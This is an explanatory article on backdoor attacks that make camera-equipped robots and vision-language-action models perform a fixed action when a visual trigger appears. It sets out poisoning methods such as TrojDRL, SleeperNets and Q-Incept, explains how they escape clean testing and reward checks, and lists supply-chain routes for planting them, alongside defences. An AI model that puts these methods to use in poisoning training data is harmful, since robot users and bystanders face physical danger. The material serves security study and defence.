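# Visual trigger attacks on camera-equipped robots

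## What a visual trigger attack on a robot is

A visual trigger attack takes control of a camera-equipped robot through what its camera sees. An attacker tampers with the robot's training so that it works normally until a chosen pattern or object comes into view, then carries out one fixed action regardless of the situation. For example, the robot might accelerate forward "no matter the consequences" when its camera picks up a certain QR code. This hypothetical example comes from the plain-language summary of *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

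The paper's experiments differed from the example, and all of them ran in simulation. In four Atari games and a simplified highway merge, the software agent worked from images, and the trigger was a six-by-six checkerboard in the top left corner. A simulated car also learned to accelerate when triggered, but it had no camera, and its trigger was an extra on/off value added to its sensor readings. A year later, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related attack on real robots, one of which accelerated into a collision when the trigger was in view.

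### How a camera robot works

A robot that steers by camera repeats a loop many times a second. Its sensors deliver an *observation*, which is everything the controller receives at one moment, including the camera image and often range readings or joint positions. The *policy*, a trained function, turns that observation into the next movement command. The motors carry out the command, the robot moves slightly, and the sensors deliver a new observation.

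*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. Its camera takes 22 to 24 pictures a second, and software shrinks each one to 84 by 84 pixels. A laser scanner measures distances all round the robot about seven times a second, and the policy receives 36 of them. Each observation is therefore 21,168 colour values and 36 distances, which the policy, a neural network, converts into a driving command. Nothing in this loop checks whether the command is sensible. If the network outputs a command to drive forward at full speed, the robot does so unless it also has a *protective stop*, a halt that a safety system imposes without relying on the policy.

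The TurtleBot3's task was to reach a goal without hitting anything. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and a program scores every step. That score is the *reward*. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that reaching the goal earns 10 points, a collision costs 10, and every other step earns nothing. Training looks beyond the single step to the *return*, the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting less. The *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

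return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose there is a box between the robot and the goal, and γ is 0.9. A route round the left of the box reaches the goal on the fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The route round the right takes eight moves and returns about 4.8. Driving straight on hits the box on the third move and returns −8.1. Training pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest return, so the robot learns to go left. A robot with a hidden behaviour also learns to go left, and drives into the box only when the trigger is in view, because somebody arranged its training so that driving straight on seemed to give the highest return when the trigger was there.

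A robot that learns by trial and error needs many attempts. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato trained their simulated car for 3 million steps. At ten commands a second, a real robot would have to drive non-stop for about 83 hours to collect that many, and it would crash often early on. So developers mostly train the policy in a simulator and then load it onto the robot. Huang and colleagues did this too, setting the simulated camera and scanner to match the real ones.

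Other robots learn by imitation. A *vision-language-action model* is a large model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), explains that most such models learn from recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the actions that the demonstrator took. Developers usually *fine-tune* an existing model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of data for a new task. An attacker has no reward to alter here but can still tamper with the demonstrations.

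### Backdoor, trigger and target action

A *backdoor*, which some papers call a trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a condition. The *target action* is what the attacker wants the robot to do whenever the trigger is in view.

Visual trigger attacks are older than their use on robots. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace them to 2017 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. That year, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class the attacker had picked. A misclassified picture may do little harm by itself, but a robot's output is a movement, which can cause harm within a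 second.

The target action can be a single command, such as "accelerate", or a much longer sequence. In *BEAT* (2025), a household agent told to clean the room sees a knife and instead picks it up and places it on the sofa. Some attacks have no specific target action. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a *runtime detector* (a program that monitors a running model and raises an alarm when the model behaves as if triggered), compares three attacks on a simulated task in which a robot arm should put soup and tomato sauce into a basket. Under one attack, the arm moves away from the groceries. Under another, it competently picks up and carries the wrong box. Under the third, the gripper opens at the wrong moment.

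An attacker who plants a backdoor has two aims, which Rathbun, Oprea and Amato define exactly. The first is a high *attack success rate*, which is how often the robot performs the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present. Write s for a situation, δ(s) for the same situation with the trigger added, a⁺ for the target action and π⁺ for the poisoned policy. The attacker wants the probability π⁺(δ(s), a⁺), averaged over all situations, to be as close to 1 as possible. The average includes situations in which a⁺ is disastrous, which is what "no matter the consequences" means.

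The attacker's other aim is to leave *clean performance* unchanged, meaning how well the robot does its proper task when no trigger is present. The attacker tries to minimize the average of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|, where V is the return a policy can expect from situation s in the ordinary task, and π is a policy from the same training without interference.

These aims can conflict. A higher *poisoning rate*, the share of training steps or examples that the attacker alters, tends to make the trigger more reliable but leaves less unaltered training on the real task. The rate an attacker needs varies widely. In the four Atari games, altering 0.3 per cent of steps or fewer was enough to produce the target action every time the trigger appeared, while in the highway merge, altering 10 per cent raised the attack's average success rate to only about 62 per cent.

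Success rates from different papers also can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato average the probability of the target action over moments when the trigger is present. A robot with continuously variable speed rarely hits an exact target value, so Rathbun, Lin and colleagues count a triggered moment as a success when every component of the command is within 0.2 of the target. Huang and colleagues report the share of trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the trigger.

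### Why the robot passes its tests

Testing a new robot before deployment usually measures its clean performance, meaning how well it works with no trigger present, and the attacker has taken care to preserve this. In real-world trials without a trigger, the backdoored TurtleBot3 of Huang and colleagues reached its goal without collision 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for a policy with no backdoor. A tester would need roughly 3,500 runs of each policy to distinguish a gap that small from chance by the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power). The tester also has no clean copy to compare with. When the researchers put a printed patch on the floor, the same robot carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5 per cent of trials.

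More testing of the same kind reveals little, because the trigger is unlikely to appear. Formal definitions of these attacks require that situations with the trigger never overlap with ordinary ones. In practice, according to the NIST glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that it neither disrupts the system's usual work nor makes users suspicious. Ten thousand more runs through an ordinary corridor would therefore mostly show the robot behaving well. *BEAT* describes an attack that relies on this, in which users see that a published model does well on standard tasks, download it, and install the backdoor along with it.

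An attack that doesn't preserve clean performance is much easier to catch. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues adapted an earlier method, SleeperNets, to a simulated road intersection. With the trigger present, the robot took the target action 99.8 per cent of the time, but its average return on the proper task fell to 158.6, against 238.4 for a robot with no backdoor, a drop that a competent tester would notice. The researchers' own method had a lower success rate, 92.3 per cent, but kept the return at 226.7, which makes it more useful to an attacker.

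### The robot does not read the QR code

In the example, the robot's policy has learned to connect the look of the QR code with a certain action. The robot does not decode a command from the code, so the code need not contain any data.

In the shrunken image that reaches the TurtleBot3's policy, the trigger patch covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smallest standard QR code is a grid of 21 by 21 squares, so a QR code in that spot would have more squares than pixels, and no program could recover its contents from the image. The patch could still work as a trigger, because a network can tell a speckled square from bare floor without resolving every speck. Switching off a robot's QR reader, if it had one, would therefore not protect it from the attack.

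The trigger could therefore be an ordinary object, such as a mug or a block of foam, instead of a code, provided the policy can tell it apart from its surroundings. *BadVLA* (2025) tested this on OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, in simulated table-top tasks. The attack aimed to make the model fail its task, not to produce a chosen movement. With a red mug as the trigger, the attack success rate was above 93 per cent on every group of tasks. Without the mug, the model still completed 96.7 per cent of the tasks in one group. A red stick also worked as a trigger. The NIST catalogue cites earlier work on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

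### Two attacks that look similar

Two other kinds of attack work through a robot's camera and are easy to confuse with a backdoor, but neither requires access to training.

An *adversarial example* is an image or object crafted to fool a model that the attacker has not altered, by exploiting weaknesses in what the model has already learned. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that classifiers labeled as speed limit signs, and image changes that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. Because the attacker can't change the model, there may be limits to what a crafted image can make a robot do. *AttackVLA* (2025) similarly argues that backdoors suit targeted manipulation better, because the model can learn a new action "beyond its original capabilities". This argument is persuasive for a long sequence of arm movements, but it matters less for "accelerate", which any driving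 policy can already do.

The other attack uses a sign with words on it. Some robots use a large model that can read, and such a model may treat text in the scene as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) show in *CHAI* that this works on models nobody has tampered with, though not with every sign. A driving model that had stopped for pedestrians ignored a sign with the word "Proceed", then obeyed the same word in different colours. An attacker may therefore have to tune a sign's appearance as well as its wording, which somewhat blurs the line between command signs and adversarial examples.

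These attacks are easier to distinguish from backdoors. If someone trained a second copy of the robot's policy without interference and showed it the same scene, the QR code that sent the first robot forward should have no effect, because only the tampered training connected that code with that action. A crafted sticker or a command sign might well work on the copy too. Li, Yin and colleagues organise their survey by when the attack happens, placing backdoors under training-time attacks, and crafted patches and deceptive instructions under attacks on the finished model. A backdoor still needs its trigger to appear in front of the working robot. When the trigger is an everyday object such as a mug or a kitchen knife, that can happen without the attacker nearby.

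## How training makes one action best whatever follows

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no separate rule against crashing, so the robot in the earlier example avoids the box only because driving into it earned a lower return in training than going around it. A box with a trigger patch beside it is a different observation, so training can attach a different return to driving into it.

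Explicit safety limits don't rule this out. Some developers train a robot to earn reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, under a cap. The policy learns to respect the cap from its training data, so an attacker who alters the data can teach it an exception. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoor for such agents. The policy picks the best safe action in ordinary situations and the best unsafe one when the trigger is present, so it breaks the safety limits only in runs with the trigger.

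A crash cuts off later reward, so ordinary training discourages the target action, with or without a trigger. Three published methods, TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, counteract this in different ways. All three assume that someone can tamper with the data while the robot trains.

### A problem with two actions

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Q-Incept, compares the methods on a very small problem. An agent begins in a situation named Start and can take one of two actions. The safe action gives no immediate reward but leads to a situation that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, forever. The target action gives no reward and ends the episode (a single attempt at the task), as a crash would.

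With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe action returns

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

and the target action returns 0. Without tampering, the agent learns the safe action, and a trigger in the picture makes no difference. The attacker wants the target action to come out ahead when the trigger is present at Start, and wants the ordinary comparison to stay at 9 against 0.

### TrojDRL pays a fixed reward

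The oldest of the three methods rewards the agent for taking the target action when the trigger is present. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) added a small patch to the image on a few training steps, then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. Later papers write these rewards as +c and −c, where c is any fixed amount. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action on half of the steps with the patch and some other action on the rest.

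The attack worked well in six Atari games. Tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025 per cent, was enough in some of them, and the agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, an attacked agent lost a life after an average of 24 frames with the patch in view, compared with 723 for an agent with no backdoor.

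In the two-action problem, the same bribe gives the target action a return of c when the trigger is present. The safe action gets a reward of −c and then its usual 9, for a return of 9 − c. The target action has the higher return only if c is above 4.5. TrojDRL's original reward of 1 would fail here, because the target action would return 1 and the safe action would return 8.

More generally, fixed rewards can separate two actions by at most 2c, so they work only where the target action loses less than 2c in later reward. That loss grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.99, the safe action returns 99, so c must exceed 49.5.

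This helps explain the good results in Atari games. As Rathbun, Oprea and Amato point out, the player in Breakout can often stop moving for several steps and lose nothing, so a small reward for stopping is enough. A robot a metre from a wall would lose much more by accelerating.

Making c very large doesn't always work. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that for some tasks no fixed c succeeds, however large. The argument also applies to the two-action problem if the trigger stays in view after the safe action and the agent can then collect +c on every later step by taking the target action where it does no harm. Choosing the safe action at Start loses c once and gains 9c afterwards, for a total of 8c. Choosing the target action at Start gains c and ends the episode. Doubling c doubles both totals, so the agent still gains more by choosing the safe action and collecting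 the attacker's later bonuses.

Fixed bonuses can also spoil the robot's ordinary behaviour. The *SleeperNets* paper describes a short route and a long route to a finish where the reward is also c. Because the trigger appears at random, the long route offers an extra chance of a bonus. The agent prefers the long route once γ + β exceeds 1, where β is the poisoning rate. That requires a poisoning rate above 10 per cent when γ is 0.9, but only above 1 per cent when γ is 0.99. Unexplained detours reduce the robot's clean performance and may raise suspicion.

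*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by a separate research group, reports the same weakness in experiments with fixed rewards on six simulated tasks and 38 different backdoors. Results varied widely with the reward, some attacks failed, and no single value suited every case. A larger reward tended to strengthen the backdoor but make the agent worse at its proper task. The paper's method adjusts the reward during training while monitoring the backdoor's strength and the agent's performance on that task.

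The 2c limit also hinders an attacker who targets the most dangerous moments. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) chose steps where the target action would do the most damage, measured as the best action's return minus the target action's. This difference is 9 at Start in the two-action problem. With a trigger tuned to the agent's learning, they reached 100 per cent success in four Atari games. But when *SleeperNets* tested the method with a plain trigger on a simulated highway merge, the attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato think this is probably because the most important moments are also the hardest to poison, as the 2c limit would predict.

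### SleeperNets cancels what comes afterwards

SleeperNets adapts the reward to whatever the future holds. On a triggered step, the attacker replaces the reward with

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. In the second term, s′ is the next situation, and V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from there. The attacker thus subtracts the agent's expected future return in advance.

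The consequence takes only a few lines to derive. The value of any situation is the average, over the actions the policy might take, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For a triggered situation δ(s), where π(δ(s), a) is the probability that the policy picks action a, this gives

V(δ(s)) = Σₐ π(δ(s), a) × (r + γV(s′))

= Σₐ π(δ(s), a) × (1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′))

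= Σₐ π(δ(s), a) × 1[a = a⁺]

= π(δ(s), a⁺)

The two γV(s′) terms cancel for every next state s′, so the result holds even when s′ is random. The terms for all other actions are zero, which leaves only the probability of choosing the target action.

The value of a triggered situation is therefore 1 for an agent that always takes the target action and 0 for one that never does. If the action leads to a crash, the sum does not include the crash. Training increases value, and the only way to increase it here is to make the target action more likely.

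In the two-action problem, the target action ends the episode, so there is no future return to subtract and its return is 1. The safe action receives an immediate reward of −9 and then earns its usual 9, for a return of 0. The target action therefore has the higher return, as it would at any discount factor.

As a result, Start is worth 9 without the trigger but only 1 with it, so an agent might learn to avoid places that could lead to a triggered Start. SleeperNets prevents this by also changing the reward on the step before. It subtracts the discounted value of the triggered situation and adds that of the same situation without the trigger. Here the extra reward is −0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.2. Every ordinary situation then keeps exactly the value it had in the original task.

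A real attacker doesn't know V(s′). SleeperNets estimates it after the episode ends by adding up the discounted rewards the agent went on to receive. TrojDRL can't do this because it sets each reward as the step happens, before the later rewards are known.

In simulation, with 0.5 per cent of steps poisoned in the highway merge, SleeperNets succeeded every time, while a version of TrojDRL that doesn't force actions succeeded 57 per cent of the time. SleeperNets also averaged 100 per cent success on the study's five other tasks, which included Atari games, a simulated robot car and Bitcoin trading. The attacked agents still earned at least 96.5 per cent of the return of an agent with no backdoor.

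### Strange rewards give the attack away

To cancel a future worth 9, an attacker needs a reward of −9, in a problem whose natural rewards are all 0 or 1. With γ at 0.99, the future is worth 99 and the attacker needs −99. The *SleeperNets* paper names the need for such large rewards as the method's main limitation, since a developer could scan for outliers. In the game Q*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line check for values outside the natural range would catch these without false alarms.

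The developer may stop the attack without looking for it, because many training programs routinely clip rewards to a fixed range or rescale them to help the agent learn. If rewards are limited to between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets can at most give 1 for the target action and 0 for the safe one. The safe action still leads to 9 in later reward, compared with a total of 1 for the target action, so the attack fails. It would fail at any discount factor above one half.

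The attack still fails if the attacker forces the agent to take the target action. The agent then tries the action more often, but each time the episode ends and the return is still 1. But Ma, Zhou and colleagues call forced actions crucial when a robot's commands vary continuously. Both findings can hold because a robot with a continuous throttle may almost never hit the target value by chance, and it can't learn to prefer an action it has never tried. Forcing the action gives the robot examples to learn from, but the attacker still has to make them look rewarding.

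In the highway merge, SleeperNets succeeded every time with 0.5 per cent of steps poisoned and no limit on rewards. When rewards were restricted to their natural range, it succeeded only 1.5 per cent of the time, even with 10 per cent of steps poisoned. According to the plain-language summary of the Q-Incept paper, results like this could give developers a false sense of security.

### Q-Incept changes the record of what the agent did

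Q-Incept keeps rewards within their natural range and instead falsifies which action the agent took. After an episode, the attacker searches the training record for steps where the agent chose well. In some of these steps, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the agent's action with the target action, but leaves the record of what happened next unchanged.

Suppose a robot car approached a parked van, steered round it and reached its goal. The altered record of this trip adds a trigger to the picture and changes the action to "accelerate", but keeps the clear road and successful trip that followed. The policy learns from this record that accelerating when the trigger appears leads to success, even though the car never encountered the trigger or accelerated at the van.

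The attacker also uses steps where the agent chose badly. Inserting the trigger there without changing the action makes actions other than the target look worse. Each altered step receives the highest natural reward if its action is the target and the lowest otherwise.

In the two-action problem, the attacker takes an episode in which the agent chose the safe action at Start and relabels that choice as the target action. The target action then appears to earn an immediate 1, plus the 9 that really followed the safe action, for a return of 10. The safe action earns 0 and then 9, for a return of 9. The target action therefore has the higher return, although no single reward falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

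| Training data | Target action | Safe action | Better action when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0 | 9 | Safe |
| TrojDRL, rewards of ±c | c | 9 − c | Target, if c is above 4.5 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 | Target |
| TrojDRL or SleeperNets, rewards from 0 to 1 | 1 | 9 | Safe |
| Q-Incept, rewards from 0 to 1 | 10 | 9 | Target |

The best action's margin is only 1, however large the later reward becomes. With γ at 0.99, the values would be 100 and 99. A margin of 1 is enough in theory, but a neural network training on noisy data may take longer to learn a difference of 1 per cent than one of 10 per cent.

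To find the good choices, the attacker must estimate how much each action was worth. Q-Incept trains a second network to do this, using the agent's ordinary experience. The extra work slowed training on Q*bert to 730 steps a second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets, and Rathbun, Oprea and Amato accept that a developer might notice the slowdown.

They also tested whether the relabelling was responsible for the attack's success. On a simulated task in which an agent defends a computer network, Q-Incept succeeded 93 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of steps poisoned. When they removed only the relabelling, the success rate never rose above 5 per cent.

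Other methods evade reward checks in different ways. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that keeps its altered rewards consistent with the agent's value estimates, and reports nearly 100 per cent success in 12 Atari games. Daze, the method that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues tried on real robots, does not need to see or change the rewards. Checking rewards takes little effort and catches the older attacks, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the newer ones are absent.

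### What the proofs assume

SleeperNets and Q-Incept each come with two theorems, which are much the same for both. Under the first, which concerns attack success, the target action is the best action in every triggered situation of the altered task. Under the second, which concerns clean performance, a policy is optimal in ordinary situations of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An agent that mastered the altered task would therefore perform the original task optimally and take the target action whenever the trigger appeared, so in principle the attacker doesn't have to trade clean performance against attack success.

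Both theorems describe an optimal policy, but real training only approximates one, because it stops after a limited number of steps and because what a neural network learns from one picture also affects how it responds to similar ones. The theorems don't establish how close training will get to an optimal policy with a given amount of data.

The proofs also assume that triggered situations never occur in normal operation. If they did, the target action would sometimes have its real consequences and sometimes the false ones after the same observation. The simulated car's on/off trigger ruled this out, but a camera might capture the trigger by chance, especially if the trigger is an everyday object. *SleeperNets* says the attack can still work if chance appearances are rare enough during training. Cui and colleagues rely on the same assumption in their proof that a backdoor is always possible.

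A more technical assumption is that each triggered observation corresponds to exactly one ordinary observation. A printed patch can break this assumption, since two scenes that differ only behind the patch produce the same image. According to the *SleeperNets* paper, this doesn't hinder the attack in practice.

Q-Incept's theorems describe an altered world in which an agent that chooses the target action gets the results of the truly best action. The working attack can only edit the record afterwards, so it also needs an accurate estimate of which actions were good. If the estimate is poor, the attacker may relabel mediocre actions as the target action, which will then look mediocre too.

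### The simulated car and the highway merge

The simulated test closest to the QR code example is the robot car, which must reach a goal safely, although it steers by laser rather than by camera. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato trained five agents for each attack and kept all rewards within their natural range.

| Task and target action | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
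| Robot car, accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Robot car, accelerate | 0.05% | 100% | 84% | 53% |
| Highway merge, merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Highway merge, merge right | 7.5% | 53.0% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

When Q-Incept altered one training step in 2,000, the car accelerated every time. Q-Incept also did the least damage to the car's normal driving. At the 0.1 per cent rate, its agents averaged a return of 12.0 on the normal driving task, compared with 10.9 under TrojDRL and 9.2 under SleeperNets. SleeperNets averaged 87 per cent, but its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so an attacker couldn't have relied on it to work on any particular car.

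These figures measure how often the car chose to accelerate, not how often it hit something. The researchers suspect that the task was fairly easy to poison because the car accelerates weakly, so one wrong command does little harm, much as in Breakout. The same command would do more harm to a heavier or faster robot, and that robot's training data would contain stronger evidence against choosing it.

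In the highway merge, the agent should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road. The target action, merging right, can cause a collision, which ends the episode. Q-Incept was much less reliable here, even though the share of steps the attacker altered was a hundred times larger than for the car. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

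### Can the design of a task keep a backdoor out?

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato give three likely reasons why the highway merge task was hard to poison. Its rewards are always positive, so an attacker who stays within the task's reward range can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task in only 100,000 steps. Finally, a crash ends the episode, so the agent loses all the rewards it would have earned later. From this, they cautiously suggest that developers might be able to design tasks to limit backdoors.

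The idea is appealing because, if a crash wipes out a large amount of later reward, the actions that cause crashes would be the hardest to plant. The two-action problem works this way, and both TrojDRL and SleeperNets fail on it when rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

It doesn't defeat Q-Incept, however, and the researchers' follow-up suggests why the highway merge partly did. They repeated the attack with the same rewards and crash rule, but used a value estimate that they had fully trained on the task beforehand. Average success rose from 61.6 to 93.4 per cent. Much of the difficulty must therefore have come from the short training time, which left the attacker's estimate too little experience to learn from. An attacker who could practise on the task first wouldn't have this problem.

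Results from the game Frogger support the same conclusion. Q-Incept made agents move down every time the trigger appeared, even though a move down at the wrong moment can fail the task immediately. Training lasted 10 million steps, a hundred times as long as in the highway merge. Most robots that learn by trial and error also need long training, so few developers could protect them by keeping it short. Ending an episode at a crash and keeping rewards within a narrow range are still worth doing, since they take little effort and stop the simpler attacks.

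The developer's choice of training techniques can also help or hinder an attacker. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven common techniques for keeping a network able to learn as training continues. They ran 14,664 cases on nine simulated control tasks, with triggers in the sensor readings rather than in images. When the attacker was present from the start of training, the techniques had little effect on the backdoor, and the largest average fall in attack success was about 9 per cent. They had more effect when the attacker trained a backdoor into a finished agent. In that case, capping the size of the network's weights reduced attack success by about 17 per cent on average.

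Sharpness-aware minimisation had the opposite effect. It steers training towards solutions that still work after small changes to the network, and it seems to make a backdoor more robust too. In the robot tasks, it raised attack success from 17.8 to 32.6 per cent, and a combination of techniques raised it to 41.8 per cent.

Ma, Lin and colleagues also varied the cap on the weights in two tasks, and TrojDRL succeeded more often with every cap they tried (between 23.8 and 31.1 per cent) than with none (18.4 per cent). They still count this as protection, apparently because the backdoored agents became worse at their proper task, which would make the attack easier to notice. But on those two tasks, the cap would have been counterproductive for a developer who wanted to stop the robot from obeying a trigger.

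## Where an attacker could reach the training process

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all assume an attacker who can already alter the training data. Their experiments show what such an attacker could do, but not how anyone would get that access. Robot developers rarely build everything themselves, so an attacker could tamper with something they get from others. This may be another company's simulator, recordings made by strangers, or a downloaded model used as the starting point for the policy.

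### The training computer

To alter the data while a policy learns, an attacker would in practice need to run code on the training computer. An employee, an intruder, or the developer of a software package that the training program loads could do that. Researchers have confirmed in simulation that the tampering works once the code is running, but they gave themselves access rather than testing whether an attacker could get it.

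An attacker could use stolen login credentials to get into a robot developer's training computer. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised several software packages within days and stole credentials at each step, according to *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, by the security company VicOne. The packages included LiteLLM, which programs use to connect to language models. The compromised packages were available for about three hours, and the campaign was discovered only because a bug in the malicious code caused a crash. The campaign did not involve robots.

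NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) describes a flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform. An attacker who could reach certain parts of the software over a network could run code there without logging in. Those parts run finished policies and don't train them, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that such servers tend to have access to internal networks and datasets, and that an intruder could steal or corrupt models. A researcher had reported the flaw in December 2025, and it was still unpatched in April 2026, when the project planned to fix it in version 0.6.0. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, explained that LeRobot had mostly been a research tool, so deployment security "hasn't been a strong focus until now". Neither source describes anyone using the flaw to plant a backdoor.

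### Simulators and world models

A robot's developer installs the simulator willingly, so the simulator's maker doesn't need to break in. The simulator determines what the robot sees and what happens after each action, so a dishonest maker could make the target action appear to turn out well. Daze, the attack that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues tried on real robots, needs only this kind of control.

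*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attacker further from the robot, a company that supplies recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The company slightly alters recordings that are used to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action and that developers can use as a simulator. The world model then learns to predict false consequences, and policies trained with it learn dangerous behaviour.

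This attacker has no access to the policy's training and can't choose the instructions or rewards that developers will use later. The attacker also can't add obviously unsafe movements to the recordings, so a check of the dataset for dangerous actions may find nothing. A poisoned world model could reach many developers. Training the world model Cosmos Predict 2.5 took 4,096 high-end chips, so most robot developers are likely to use a public model rather than train their own. The paper reports that the attack is effective, but it assumes that a dishonest supplier can get its recordings into the training data of a world model that others use.

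### Shared demonstrations

Robots that learn by imitation train on recordings of tasks, which LeRobot's users share publicly. An attacker could contribute poisoned recordings without access to anyone's training computer. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) reports that the community's collection has 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes. The paper found that poisoning a vision-language-action model through its data is practical "at extremely low cost". However, the trigger was a word, not something the camera sees, and the attack only stopped the robot from doing its task. The experiment covered one task, one model and one type of robot.

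No experiment has tested whether the attack would work on the whole collection, where the poisoned episodes would be mixed with episodes from hundreds of different settings. One per cent of the collection is 229 episodes, about as many as five of its average-sized datasets contain. One determined person could probably record that many.

### How little data the attacker must alter

In a single laboratory task, an attack can work by altering a tiny share of the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) altered 1 per cent of the demonstrations for four vision-language-action models. The attack aimed to make a simulated robot pick up a certain object whenever it appeared and put it on a plate, whatever the robot had been told to do. The robot completed this task in 78.2 per cent of triggered trials on average, compared with 15.5 per cent for the best earlier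 attack at the same poisoning rate.

The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot arm. For each of four tasks, the training data contained 200 normal demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones. With the trigger, a blue cup, on the table, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its proper task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its proper task in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 62.5 per cent for a model with no backdoor.

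An outsider couldn't get this result just by contributing two bad recordings. Huang, Chen and colleagues also adjusted the trigger object's texture, size and position to suit the model, which requires a copy of the model. They controlled the training too, so they could keep what the model learned from poisoned data separate from what it learned from clean data, and merge the two at the end.

In the study's tests on one group of simulated tasks, the full method succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time. Success fell to 20.4 per cent with an unadjusted trigger, and to 68.8 per cent with the adjusted trigger but a single training process for all the data. A contributor who could study the model and design the object might therefore succeed fairly often without controlling the training, although the study didn't test an attacker with only that access.

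The earlier attacks are a better guide to what an ordinary contributor could achieve, because they use a fixed trigger and mix the poisoned data with the rest. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, one of these attacks, GoBA, made a version of OpenVLA complete the attacker's task only 17.2 per cent of the time. But the model failed its proper task in 79.5 per cent of triggered trials, compared with 5.8 per cent for a model with no backdoor. A small amount of poisoned data may be enough to disrupt a robot without giving the attacker much control over what it does instead.

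### A downloaded model

A model's publisher has complete control over it before release. Someone else can download a published model, add a backdoor and upload the altered copy. Ma, Lin and colleagues attacked finished policies in this way. In simulated robot tasks, these attacks succeeded less than a fifth of the time when the training used none of the study's techniques.

A republisher still has to persuade people to download the altered copy. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists model-sharing sites that don't guarantee a model's origin among the weaknesses that "plausibly extend to robotics pipelines". "Plausibly" is appropriate because the experiments begin after the victim has chosen the poisoned model.

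Safer file formats solve only part of the problem. Files in the common pickle format can run hidden code when a program loads them, and Hugging Face created an alternative, Safetensors, because of this danger. But a backdoor in a policy is a pattern in the network's numbers rather than code, so a file containing only numbers can still carry it.

### Does the buyer's own training remove it?

Buyers usually fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which might erase a backdoor. Two papers disagree about how often it does. *BadVLA* describes planting a backdoor in models for one group of simulated tasks, then fine-tuning the models for other groups. It reports attack success rates between 71 and 100 per cent on the new tasks.

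Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Inject Once Survive Later*. After they fine-tuned OpenVLA on clean data, the BadVLA backdoor succeeded only 31.7 per cent of the time on average. They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the buyer's fine-tuning. That may not be the whole explanation, because BadVLA puts its backdoor in the part of the model that processes images, and Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes this part. They were also testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

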